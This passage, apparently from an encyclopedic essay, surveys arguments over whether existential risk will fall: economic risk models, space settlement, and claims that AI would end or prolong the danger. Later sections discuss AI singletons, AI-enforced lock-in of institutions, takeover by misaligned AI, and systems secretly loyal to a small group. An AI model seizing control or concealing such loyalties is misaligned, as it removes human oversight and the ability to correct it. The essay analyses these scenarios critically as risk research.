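The difficulty with relying on patience is public support. Some countries have appointed commissioners for future generations or held citizens' assemblies to represent them, and Thorstad accepts that such reforms have helped, particularly with climate policy. But he doubts that a mostly impatient public would make great sacrifices for people in the distant future, or tolerate a government much more patient than itself. He allows that some other virtue, or several together, might be enough, but nobody has yet made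 that case in detail.

### Wealth

An economic argument starts from the environmental Kuznets curve, an upside-down U in which environmental damage first rises with income per person and later falls. Societies initially grow rich by burning fuel and clearing land. As they get richer, further consumption adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose from a ruined environment, so they spend more of their income on protecting it. This does not depend on people becoming wiser or more patient. Thorstad notes wide agreement that the process is too slow to prevent serious harm from climate change, but it may be fast enough to prevent the 10–20°C of warming that could threaten human survival.

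In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, applied the idea to existential risk in general. His model extends one by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Some people produce consumer goods and others produce safety, and the output of each group depends on its size and its technology. The hazard rate is

δ · *C*^ε · *H*^(−β)

where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of the safety sector, and δ, ε and β are constants. Consumption increases the risk and safety output reduces it. If ε and β are equal, only the ratio of *C* to *H* matters, so an economy in which both sectors double is exactly as dangerous as before. If ε is larger, an economy that grows evenly becomes more dangerous, and safety has to grow faster than consumption just to keep the risk constant.

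*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a "pivot to safety" as a society grows richer. While the society is poor, it gains a great deal from more consumption and accepts the danger that comes with it. As it grows richer, it gains less from more consumption and would lose a longer and better future in a catastrophe, so it moves workers and researchers into safety. The hazard rate therefore follows an existential risk Kuznets curve, rising, possibly for centuries, and then falling exponentially toward zero.

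As in the simpler models, the cumulative risk stays below one only if the hazard rate over all future time adds up to a finite total, *X*. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is then e^(−*X*). In Aschenbrenner's model, the total is finite only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption grows, and if consumption does not raise risk much more strongly than safety output reduces it. He warns that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research has rapidly diminishing returns.

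Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time-of-perils hypothesis, but he has three objections:

- **The source of the risk.** Most people who think existential risk is high are worried about AI and engineered diseases. These dangers grow with machine learning and biology, not with the quantity of goods people consume. Replacing consumption with technology in the formula would not settle the matter, because technology contributes to the output of both sectors, and results proved for consumption may not hold for it.
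- **The danger of safety research.** More workers cannot stop a large asteroid without a technology for deflecting it. But Ord and others think such a technology would be dangerous to develop, because people would be more likely to use it to send asteroids toward Earth than away from it. In this case, moving research into safety could increase the risk.
- **The way societies spend.** Aschenbrenner's result describes a society that allocates its resources optimally. Safety from existential risk benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to pay for it, and politicians with short terms have little reason to protect people in the distant future.

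### A model in which technology drives the risk

A rebuilt version of the model meets the first objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use technology in place of consumption as the source of danger. They let *A* stand for the level of technology, measured by the consumption it makes possible, and *x* for the share of that consumption that society actually enjoys. Society gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous processes or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

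δ̄ · *A*^α · *x*^β

where δ̄, α and β are constants, α is positive, and β is greater than both α and 1. In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the risk if *x* stays the same. If society also halves *x*, its consumption is unchanged and the risk is half what it was at the start.

At first, the best policy is to make no sacrifices, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. Once society is rich enough, *x* starts to fall. Whether the risk then falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches an upper limit.

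The optimal policy balances the benefit of 1% more consumption against the harm from the extra risk. If γ is 1.5, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the benefit of another 1%. The value of surviving eventually levels off, so a society four times richer accepts only half as much risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. They cite evidence that γ is above 1 and describe estimates of up to 2 as standard.

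In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year, or 10% per century. The rate peaks around 2050, and the chance of surviving all human-made risks from now on is about 65%. They chose the settings partly to make the graph clear, so the peak date is not a prediction.

By the model's formulas, the hazard rate falls slowly after the peak, eventually by only 0.4% a year, or about a third per century. It would take roughly 18 centuries to fall from the peak of about 16% per century to the 0.01% that Ord assigns to natural risk. Most of the simulated futures are still survivable, because the cumulative risk is far lower when the rate declines steadily over those centuries than when it stays at 16%. The model therefore supports a fall in risk and a long future, but not a short perilous period.

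The argument also needs growth to continue. By the time the risk reached 0.01% per century, people would be consuming more than a million times as much as they did at the peak, and nobody has measured γ near that level of wealth. If growth were slower than exponential, technology would have to improve faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology stopped improving, the hazard rate would stop falling and a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

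Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It answers the objection about consumption, but it deals with dangerous safety research mainly by assumption, since requiring β to exceed α means that a society can always lower the risk by putting all its additional capacity into safety. Asteroid deflection is a possible counterexample. A society facing many dangers of this kind might be able to become safer only by becoming poorer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a catastrophe is then unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

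### Whether societies will pay

The objection about how societies spend is the hardest to answer, though the new model does not require the great concern for the distant future that Thorstad doubts voters will ever have. Its planner can discount the future at an ordinary rate, 2% a year in the simulation, and still drive the risk toward zero. Growing richer affects policy in much the same way as becoming more patient.

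But the planner acts for everyone, and under the simulation's settings society gives up about 70% of its potential consumption within a century of the peak and more than 90% within two. Consumption still grows at about 0.8% a year, so nobody has to become poorer than their parents. Even so, voters would have to keep taking most of the gains from new technology as safety rather than consumption.

Estimates of what people should be willing to pay to reduce risk suggest that current policy is far from optimal. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most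 of the cases he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

Ord estimated that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. One percent of American GDP is thousands of times as much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that Ord's figure leaves out the cost of regulation and much of the spending on smaller disasters, so it understates the effort. The Covid response shows that rich societies will pay a great deal for safety when people are visibly dying, but an existential catastrophe might not give them that warning.

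A poor policy response could prevent risk from falling at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is proportional to the level of technology, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. If technology grows more slowly than linearly over time, humanity may survive indefinitely. If it grows faster, the safety measures cannot keep up and a catastrophe is certain. They conclude that faster growth usually reduces cumulative risk if policy responds well, but that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse this.

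### Risk from inventing things

Most of these results concern state risk, which a society can reduce by passing through the dangerous stage quickly. In the simulation, jumping ahead ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, even though it makes the next few years more dangerous. Permanent stagnation at today's level of technology would keep the hazard rate above zero.

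AI may be different. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk, also called step risk. They model this risk by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ.

Suppose humanity will carry out ten dangerous experiments, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If ζ is 1, the total risk is the same whether the experiments take a decade or a century, and only canceling some of them would reduce it. If ζ is greater than 1, doing them close together makes each one more dangerous. A slower pace would then help, unless faster progress led society to take more precautions.

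With the simulation's values of β and γ, brief accelerations reduce total risk as long as ζ is below 5 and society has already started making sacrifices for safety. This generous limit depends on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, but protective equipment does not, since every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore draw only limited lessons from this part of their model. Risk can still follow a Kuznets curve under transition risk, provided that safety measures are effective enough to outweigh the danger from both the level and the speed of progress.

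The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper (2025) emphasizes the combination of state risk and transition risk. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes cumulative risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business blog 2PM, they explain that this rate can also have an upper limit, because faster growth reduces state risk but may increase transition risk. 2PM takes the paper as an argument against pausing technology, which goes too far. The result rules out permanent stagnation as the safest course when some state risk exists, but a temporary pause on one unusually dangerous technology is a different policy. The 2024 version states that the argument does not count against regulating risky technologies.

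### AI as a single gamble

One model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) treats AI as a pure step risk. Society decides whether to adopt advanced AI, which carries a one-time risk of killing everyone immediately. If people survive, they enjoy much faster growth and face no further existential risk from AI. Jones asks how large the initial risk could be before adopting AI became a mistake.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. AI either raises growth to 10% a year or immediately makes consumption infinite, and it may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

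| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The first two columns of results support the wealth argument. When extra consumption loses its value quickly, even infinite consumption does not justify a large chance of extinction. The last two columns weaken the argument, because people who value their lives highly also value a technology that would help them live longer. They may accept a one-in-four chance of extinction in exchange for another century of life. Discounting the future less makes people more cautious if AI offers only consumption, but if AI also halves the death rate, it raises the risk they would accept to above 90%. A rich society that values survival highly might therefore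 take enormous risks with AI for the sake of better medicine.

Jones acknowledges that these results assume a planner who regards a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse and would accept less risk.

The model assumes that danger from AI will be brief, so it is not evidence for that claim. In the model, a society that survives the gamble never has to repeat it with a more capable system. If it did, and accepted a 5% risk each time, its chance of surviving ten rounds would be only about 60%.

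### Settling other planets

Sagan's own solution was for humanity to spread to other worlds. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that humanity can survive in the long term only by settling space, and Elon Musk has given a similar reason for wanting to settle Mars. If disasters on different planets are independent, and each of ten self-sufficient settlements has a 1% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century is one in 10²⁰.

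Asteroids and supervolcanoes fit this description well, but they account for little of the risk. Even if settlements removed all of the natural risk in Ord's estimates, along with the risks from climate change and nuclear war, the total risk over the next hundred years would fall only from about 16.7% to 16.5%. Most of the rest comes from AI and engineered diseases. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", and thinks that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably also send it to Mars.

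Settlements many light-years apart would be safer, since their inhabitants might have years to prepare for a threat from elsewhere. But Thorstad expects that spreading that far would take many millennia. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have less than a 3% chance of surviving even two millennia.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) replies that only some settlements need to survive. Long distances would make war between planets difficult and give people less to fight about, just as countries that rarely interact seldom go to war. Ord thinks the danger from unaligned AI is almost completely correlated across planets, because a system that threatened one could probably reach the others. Rendall answers that a dangerous program sent to a settlement can't arrive unless someone there receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious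 or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might cut off all contact. Others might give up modern technology. If there were enough settlements, the small minority that survived could still have a very large future.

Readers of Rendall's essay objected that a hostile AI would not need a receiver, because it could send a killer probe, which would be far easier than sending a human colony. They also said that present spacecraft can reach Pluto in only about ten years, and that settlements on other planets would be more fragile than cities on Earth. Rendall thinks an attacker would need strange motives to pursue isolated settlers across the solar system, and that defenders who saw a probe coming would have the advantage. One reader answered that an AI that wanted every available resource would have the same reason to attack a remote colony as to attack people on Earth.

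Another reader pointed out that settlers would probably need technology at least as advanced as today's to stay alive. This makes Rendall's low-technology refuges hard to imagine anywhere but on a planet much like Earth. His isolated settlements might also need their own superintelligent AI to keep a hostile AI from contacting them, in which case the protection would depend partly on AI.

Spreading out could even increase the risk. If a single colony could create something that destroyed all the others, such as self-replicating weapons, every new colony would add to the danger. Ten colonies that each had a 1% chance of doing so in a century would together create a risk of almost 10%. If each could destroy only itself, losing all ten would be very unlikely. The argument therefore depends on whether the worst technologies can spread between settlements, and nobody knows enough about future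 weapons to predict that.

According to The Space Review, the political scientist Daniel Deudney classes space settlement with nuclear war as an existential threat in his book *Dark Skies*, and recommends delaying settlement for at least several centuries, if it happens at all. Christopher Lankhof, by contrast, argues in *Security Among The Stars* that settlement can greatly improve humanity's security at a manageable cost if people shape the effort well from the beginning. Rendall claims only that an astronomical amount could be at stake. He does not conclude that humanity should settle space, and he accepts that doing so might create worse dangers or spread suffering to other planets.

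### The argument Thorstad sets aside

Growing wealth offers a coherent explanation of how existential risk could fall far enough for humanity to have a long future. Unity would help by making governments more willing to act on the incentives that wealth creates, and distant settlements could eventually protect some people from disasters elsewhere. But these arguments don't give a good reason to expect risk to fall by a factor of 2,000 within a few centuries. Someone who accepts Thorstad's objections could still believe that risk will decline slowly, which would make the future more valuable than his constant-risk model implies.

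In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI may end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says that assessing it depends on conceptual and empirical questions about AI that are too difficult to settle in one paper. Rendall thinks this omission "puts a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument. Of the proposed causes of a fall in risk, advanced AI is the one that could plausibly act soon and reduce almost every other risk at once.

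## Arguments that aligned AI would end the danger

People who expect AI to end the time of perils propose several mechanisms. Some think humanity will face the danger from AI only once, when it first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Others expect a single power, run by AI or equipped with it, to suppress every other threat. Carl Shulman expects a range of new technologies to deal with the dangers one by one. Another argument relies on lock-in, in which certain values or institutions become stable for an extremely long time. These ideas often appear together, but evidence for one may not support the others.

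### A danger faced only once

In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall objects to treating the chance of extinction as the same every year. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed an annual chance of 0.1%. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds the first figure plausible and the second much too low. A constant rate suits state risks such as asteroids and nuclear weapons, but Rendall regards superintelligence as a step risk.

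Rendall adds a point from the economist Talbot Page about dangers that may not exist. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, but the answer is the same in every century, so humanity does not run that risk repeatedly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI destroys any civilization that develops it, and an 80% chance that it is harmless. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving AI, however many centuries pass, whereas a separate 20% risk in every century would almost certainly destroy humanity eventually.

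Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher Rendall draws on, compares building superintelligence to putting up a sail. A sailor may fall overboard doing this but only has to do it once. In Cotton-Barratt's example, putting up the sail carries a 50% risk, everything else is safe, and nobody knows when the attempt will come. The chance of an attempt is one in three in the next century and gradually falls if centuries pass without one. The hazard rate is then about 17% in the next century, 1.3% in the tenth and 0.02% in the hundredth.

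On these assumptions, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving indefinitely, although nobody can say in which century the danger will end. Someone who represented the same expectations in Thorstad's model as a long perilous period with a 17% risk in every century would badly underestimate humanity's chances.

One critic of the comparison pointed to nuclear weapons, which are still dangerous long after their invention. Cotton-Barratt agreed about nuclear weapons but thought most of the danger from AI was different. Cotton-Barratt argued that an advanced society can probably be arranged in some way that keeps risk very low, and that if so, people will look for that arrangement and have a reasonable chance of reaching it. The critic asked why risk should not settle at around 1% instead. Cotton-Barratt accepted that it might, and that humanity's future would then be much shorter.

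The sail therefore illustrates how a passing danger behaves, but gives no reason to think that AI is one. Developers who build one superintelligence may build others, with different designs and owners, and any of them could go wrong. Rendall accepts that some risk might persist unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. Even if the danger from AI did pass, the other risks in Ord's estimates, which total about 7% a century, would remain.

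### A single power over everything else

Both problems would disappear if a benign superintelligence became a singleton, a single decision-making body with effective control over the world. Bostrom coined the term, and Thorstad takes this version of the argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Like a united humanity, a singleton would have no rivals to arm against and could not leave others to pay for its safety. It could monitor laboratories and data centers everywhere to stop a small group from releasing an engineered disease or building a hostile AI. It could also slow a line of research until it understood the dangers, including some that nobody has yet imagined. A world government without AI might do some of this, but superintelligence would make monitoring cheaper and predictions better.

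If aligned superintelligence would remove most other risks, delaying it would prolong humanity's exposure to them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs this exposure against the extra time that a delay would give researchers to work on alignment. It concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others. With Ord's estimates, a ten-year delay would expose humanity to a risk of about 0.8% from other sources. The delay would be worthwhile if the extra decade of research cut the AI risk from 10% to below about 9.3%. This calculation assumes that superintelligence would remove the other risks as soon as it arrived, a premise that Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* lists as controversial.

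Alignment alone would not produce a singleton. An aligned system reliably does what someone intends. If many people own such systems and one of them wants a weapon, alignment only makes that person's system more useful. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence confers, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, rather than a "rogue" system that escapes control. Nielsen also thinks that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

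Someone who accepts Nielsen's point can still hope for a singleton, but then has to explain how one body would come to control the world and why it would be benign. Humanity's safety would also depend on that single institution. If it removed every outside danger, the post-peril risk would be the chance that it failed through a hidden flaw, an intruder or a change in its aims. A risk of one in a million per century would mean an average of one failure every hundred million years.

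### Seven separate protections

Shulman's argument rests on seven developments, listed in a 2022 comment on the EA Forum essay *The discount rate is not zero*. Shulman thinks it "quite likely" that these developments will end the danger if civilization survives. The argument does not require a single ruler.

Two of the seven arguments concern natural disasters and nuclear winter. The first is that wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters, for example by letting them deflect asteroids or grow food without sunlight after a supervolcanic eruption. The second is that similar technology would protect neutral countries from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and ruins harvests around the world. But these disasters account for very little of the risk in Ord's estimates.

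Protection against disease would matter far more. Shulman expects cheap detection, barriers and sterilization to be everywhere. An epidemic dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If an engineered virus would otherwise spread from each person to ten others, these measures would have to prevent over 90% of infections. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps do not depend on identifying the virus, so they could work against a new one. AI might make these measures affordable sooner.

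Local production and space settlement would help survivors recover. A modern factory may rely on parts from dozens of countries, so a disaster in a few of them can halt production in the rest. Shulman expects industry to become more like information, which people can copy cheaply. Any surviving community could then rebuild from local materials and stored designs, and space settlements would add more communities that could do so.

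The last two items on the list are aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI and stable policies that AI enforces. Aligned systems might find weaknesses in software before attackers did, or detect a hostile system while it was still weak. This protection would last only as long as the aligned systems stayed ahead in skill and computing power.

A familiar problem with treaties is that a later government may break them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill describes enforcement by AI as a possible solution. Two countries could agree to make all their military and police AI systems loyal to the treaty. Each would need to verify this by understanding the other's systems in detail, which nobody can yet do. If they succeeded, neither would have to trust the other's future leaders, and they could keep the peace without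 merging into a single state.

The list is most convincing about dangers that people already understand. Ord gives unforeseen dangers of human origin a chance of about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, the same chance he gives engineered diseases. Air filters would be useless against a weapon that did not spread through the air, and stored designs would not help if nobody survived to use them. Protection against new kinds of weapon would have to come mainly from the two items that depend on AI. Shulman's comment is also very short and gives no evidence that any of the seven developments will arrive in time.

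Shulman also argues, more generally, that the world will probably keep "bouncing around" until it reaches a stable situation. If some situations last practically forever, and every century brings some chance of entering one, the world will eventually end up in one. But extinction is also permanent. Suppose that each century brings a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of reaching a stable, safe situation. The period of danger will then almost certainly be short, with only a 3% chance of lasting more than ten centuries, but the chance that it ends in safety is only one in three. If the chance of reaching safety were 1% per century instead, the chance of a safe ending would fall to about one in 21. Much therefore depends on how easily the world could reach a stable, safe situation.

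### How AI could keep an institution stable

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen aim for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not argue that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

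Past governments have fallen for reasons that might not apply to an institution staffed by AI. Leaders die and their successors want different things, whereas AI systems need not age. Loyal AI systems also would not join a coup or change sides, as soldiers and officials sometimes do. Foreign invasion has ended many states, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. It is harder to prevent new technology from spreading new values, though this would matter less to an institution that already had overwhelming power.

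An institution of this kind would first need a precise record of its aims. Writing preserves only a little of what people think, and nobody can ask the people who wrote an old constitution about a case they never considered. An AI system could learn the founders' aims in detail and judge new cases as they would have. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

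Computers can keep such a system unchanged because they store information as discrete values, usually ones and zeros. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of a digit, and each copy has a 1% chance of changing in a given year. Once a year the institution compares the copies and resets them all to the majority value. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With 11 copies it will be wrong about once in 2 billion years, and with 21, about once in 30 quadrillion years. An AI system contains far more than one digit, but extra copies can make up for that, and modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. Institutions can also protect calculations by running each step on several machines and taking the most common answer.

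These methods work only if the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world, and eventually through space. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. AI systems with nuclear power or enough stored energy could survive several years without sunlight, and biological diseases would not affect them.

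Perfect storage does not guarantee that the institution will keep acting on its original aims. Its AI systems have to learn about the world, and what they learn may change what they value. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions:

- For an important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system and explain the situation to it.
- It could often reset its working systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
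- Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders, debate it and vote.
- If some idea kept changing the systems' values, the institution could keep them away from it. In an extreme case it could halt philosophy, or even technological progress.

Aligning these systems might be easier than aligning superintelligence, because they would only need to be human-level and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods.

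Finally, the institution would have to defend itself against people who wanted to overthrow it. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect the price to fall steeply, and they doubt that a secure institution would need to watch everyone so closely.

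"AGI and Lock-In" presents the arguments about storage and defense as solid and the argument about drifting values as less certain. Its most confident claim is that an institution could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because one that feared change could stagnate. Over longer periods, it might encounter more powerful aliens.

Drift is the most serious difficulty. Voting among copies removes random changes, but not a change that affects all the copies in the same way. If 21 systems share a flaw in their reasoning, they will all make the same mistake, and a fresh copy of the original will have the same flaw. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are also unsure about cybersecurity, since a hacker might do more damage in a highly centralized world than in a divided one. The calculations about copying show that hardware need not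 limit how long an institution lasts, but they are little evidence that its judgment would be reliable.

Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" is a version of the time-of-perils hypothesis that rests on lock-in. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls AI that could automate scientific and technological progress PASTA. Such AI might lead to very stable civilizations with fixed values, which would fill the galaxy and last for billions of years. If PASTA arrives this century, Karnofsky thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the century will be the most important of all time for intelligent life. But digital people or misaligned AI might shape these civilizations, so his argument gives a reason to expect the present period of rapid change to end, but no reason to expect a good outcome.

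### A stable future need not be a good one

An institution built to last would protect itself, but it would protect humans only if that were one of its aims. If its energy supply did not depend on the sun, it might survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth. A tyranny that kept everyone alive could still be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently destroy humanity's potential for a good future. The catastrophe would already have happened even if the chance of extinction under such a regime were one in a million per century, as the time-of-perils hypothesis requires.

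MacAskill gives the example of Stalin. If Stalin had been able to copy his own mind, or train an AI to imitate it closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later rulers might not even need to watch their subjects, because they could design new people, digital or biological, to support the regime. MacAskill also suspects that those who seized power over the whole world would be unusually likely to be sadists or psychopaths.

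Alignment would not prevent AI from bringing about a totalitarian regime. *Here Are The Pathways* lists "successful alignment to bad values" among the ways this could happen, along with systems that are secretly loyal to a small group. Better techniques for making AI obey would help such a group as much as anyone else.

A regime could start with temporary control and extend it in stages. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity," a world government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then for 40, and so on. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 5% chance of losing power in each, it has a 36% chance of surviving 20 stages, or more than 10 million years. Fear of catastrophe could help the regime stay in power, because surveillance that protects people from engineered diseases can also be used to prevent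 rebellion.

A takeover by misaligned AI could be stable too. MacAskill expects that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization of their own. Someone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the far future must therefore believe that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one, not only that a civilization is better than none. MacAskill thinks most readers will believe this, but points out that it is a judgment about the quality of the future rather than its length.

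In the example where each century has a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of reaching a stable situation, the world ends up stable one time in three. If half of the stable situations are tyrannies, it ends up stable and free only one time in six.

This alone would not defeat the argument for reducing existential risk. If a tyranny had no value and was as likely as a good outcome, preventing extinction would be worth half as much as it seemed. Differences in later risk can change the value by a factor of thousands. The argument would be weaker if tyranny were much more likely than a good outcome, or worse than extinction. Priorities would also change because, on the earlier assumptions, moving one percentage point of probability from tyranny to a good future would do twice as much good as moving one point from extinction to survival. MacAskill expects events this century to settle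 about a third of the uncertainty over how valuable the future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a compromise in which an institution resists all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Later generations could then correct their ancestors' mistakes, but they could also dismantle the protections. If there were a 0.1% chance per century that voters did so and a catastrophe followed, survivors of the AI transition could expect about 1,000 more centuries, rather than the million they could expect if the risk were one in a million per century. A society could be both free and almost perfectly safe only if its voters made that mistake extremely rarely.

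### Thorstad's response

Thorstad has not published a full reply to these arguments. The abstract of the 2022 forum version of his work says only that arguments "which do not appeal to AI" are too weak. When its readers raised the subject of AI, he replied that views about AI might provide much of the support for the astronomical value thesis, so it was important to get them right, and he asked readers to treat the question as open. *High risk, low reward* set the AI argument aside again in 2023.

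Thorstad has since been more critical. In Pierson and Gibert's *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, he said that nobody had written the argument up in a paper. The longest discussion he could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs, which fits Shulman's list. He thinks forecasts on the subject are so noisy, and so biased by the communities that produce them, that readers should mostly ignore them. He declined to give his own because he expected people to take it too seriously. When Pierson suggested that arguing back might correct the bias, Thorstad agreed, but said there had to be a substantial argument to answer.

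Thorstad said on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that anyone who expects AI to guide humanity past every danger must explain how it will become powerful enough to do so. He said the most popular version of the argument relies on the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses humans. He has criticized that hypothesis in a separate paper.

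The science writer Adam Becker quotes a harsher judgment from Thorstad in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to a reader's notes on the book, Thorstad says most outsiders find it "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" that superintelligent systems could foresee and prevent nearly every future risk. He also doubts that anyone could know so far in advance that annual risk would average no more than one in a billion, which he says humanity would need to survive for a billion years. One commenter on the notes restated the step-risk argument without giving a reason for it, replying that the danger from a hostile AGI will surely either come true or fall close to zero within a few centuries.

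Thorstad is right that the case for AI ending the danger is thinly argued, but he understates the existing arguments. *AGI and Lock-in* is long and detailed, though it defends only the claim that stable institutions are feasible. It also does not depend on the singularity hypothesis, because the institutions it describes need only human-level AI.

Human-level AI might not foresee the dangers of every new technology. An institution that relied on it might have to keep risk low by forbidding research it did not understand. A civilization governed this way would give up much of the growth that makes the far future valuable in some of Thorstad's models. But it might remain on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and if its people lived well, that alone could give their survival astronomical value.

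## Arguments that AI danger would persist

People who survive their first superintelligence will probably want to build a better one. If each new generation of AI brings its own danger, surviving the first does not end the time of perils. Other arguments for lasting danger concern the weapons AI might help people make, the difficulty of controlling AI for thousands of years, and the slow loss of human influence without any single event that makes the loss obvious.

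### The arithmetic of repeated transitions

If every generation of AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, humanity has about a 35% chance of surviving ten generations, and that chance approaches zero as the number of generations grows. If the risk starts at 10% but halves with each generation, humanity has about an 81% chance of surviving them all, however many there are.

| Risk at each transition | Chance of surviving 10 | 100 | 1,000 | All of them |
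|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | about 1 in 38,000 | effectively none | none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by 1, 2, 3, 4…) | 74% | 59% | 47% | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving) | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Let *p*ₙ be the risk at the *n*th transition for a civilization that has survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving them all is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

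If no single transition is certain to be fatal, this product is above zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. The same condition applies to risk per century. But when the risk comes from each transition, spreading the transitions over a longer time helps only if it makes each one safer, as with the dangerous experiments in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

The sum is finite if the transitions stop, either because AI reaches a technical limit or because people decide to go no further. If the transitions never stop, the risk has to fall quickly for the sum to be finite. In the second row of the table, the risk falls with every transition, but too slowly to prevent humanity from eventually dying out.

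Someone who puts the risk of the first transition at 10% need not assign the same risk to every later one. They might think it equally likely that every transition carries a 20% risk and that none carries any. At the start, they should give humanity a 50% chance of surviving an unlimited number of transitions. After ten safe ones, they should put the risk of the next at about 1.9%. Past survival is much weaker evidence of future safety if each generation of AI differs so much from the last that success with one reveals little about the next.

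The dispute is therefore over how fast risk falls from one transition to the next. That depends partly on how quickly AI will improve and whether AI systems can pass on their aims intact to their successors, both of which are unknown.

### Different transitions in different fields

*Cyborg Periods* (2023), an essay based mostly on the ideas of Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, argues that there will be many AI transitions, even without counting generations of systems. Each field of activity can pass through three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In the AI period, people contribute nothing or make the results worse. A comment on the essay proposes identifying the period by asking whether $1,000 for a project would be best spent entirely on people, split between people and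 AI, or spent entirely on AI.

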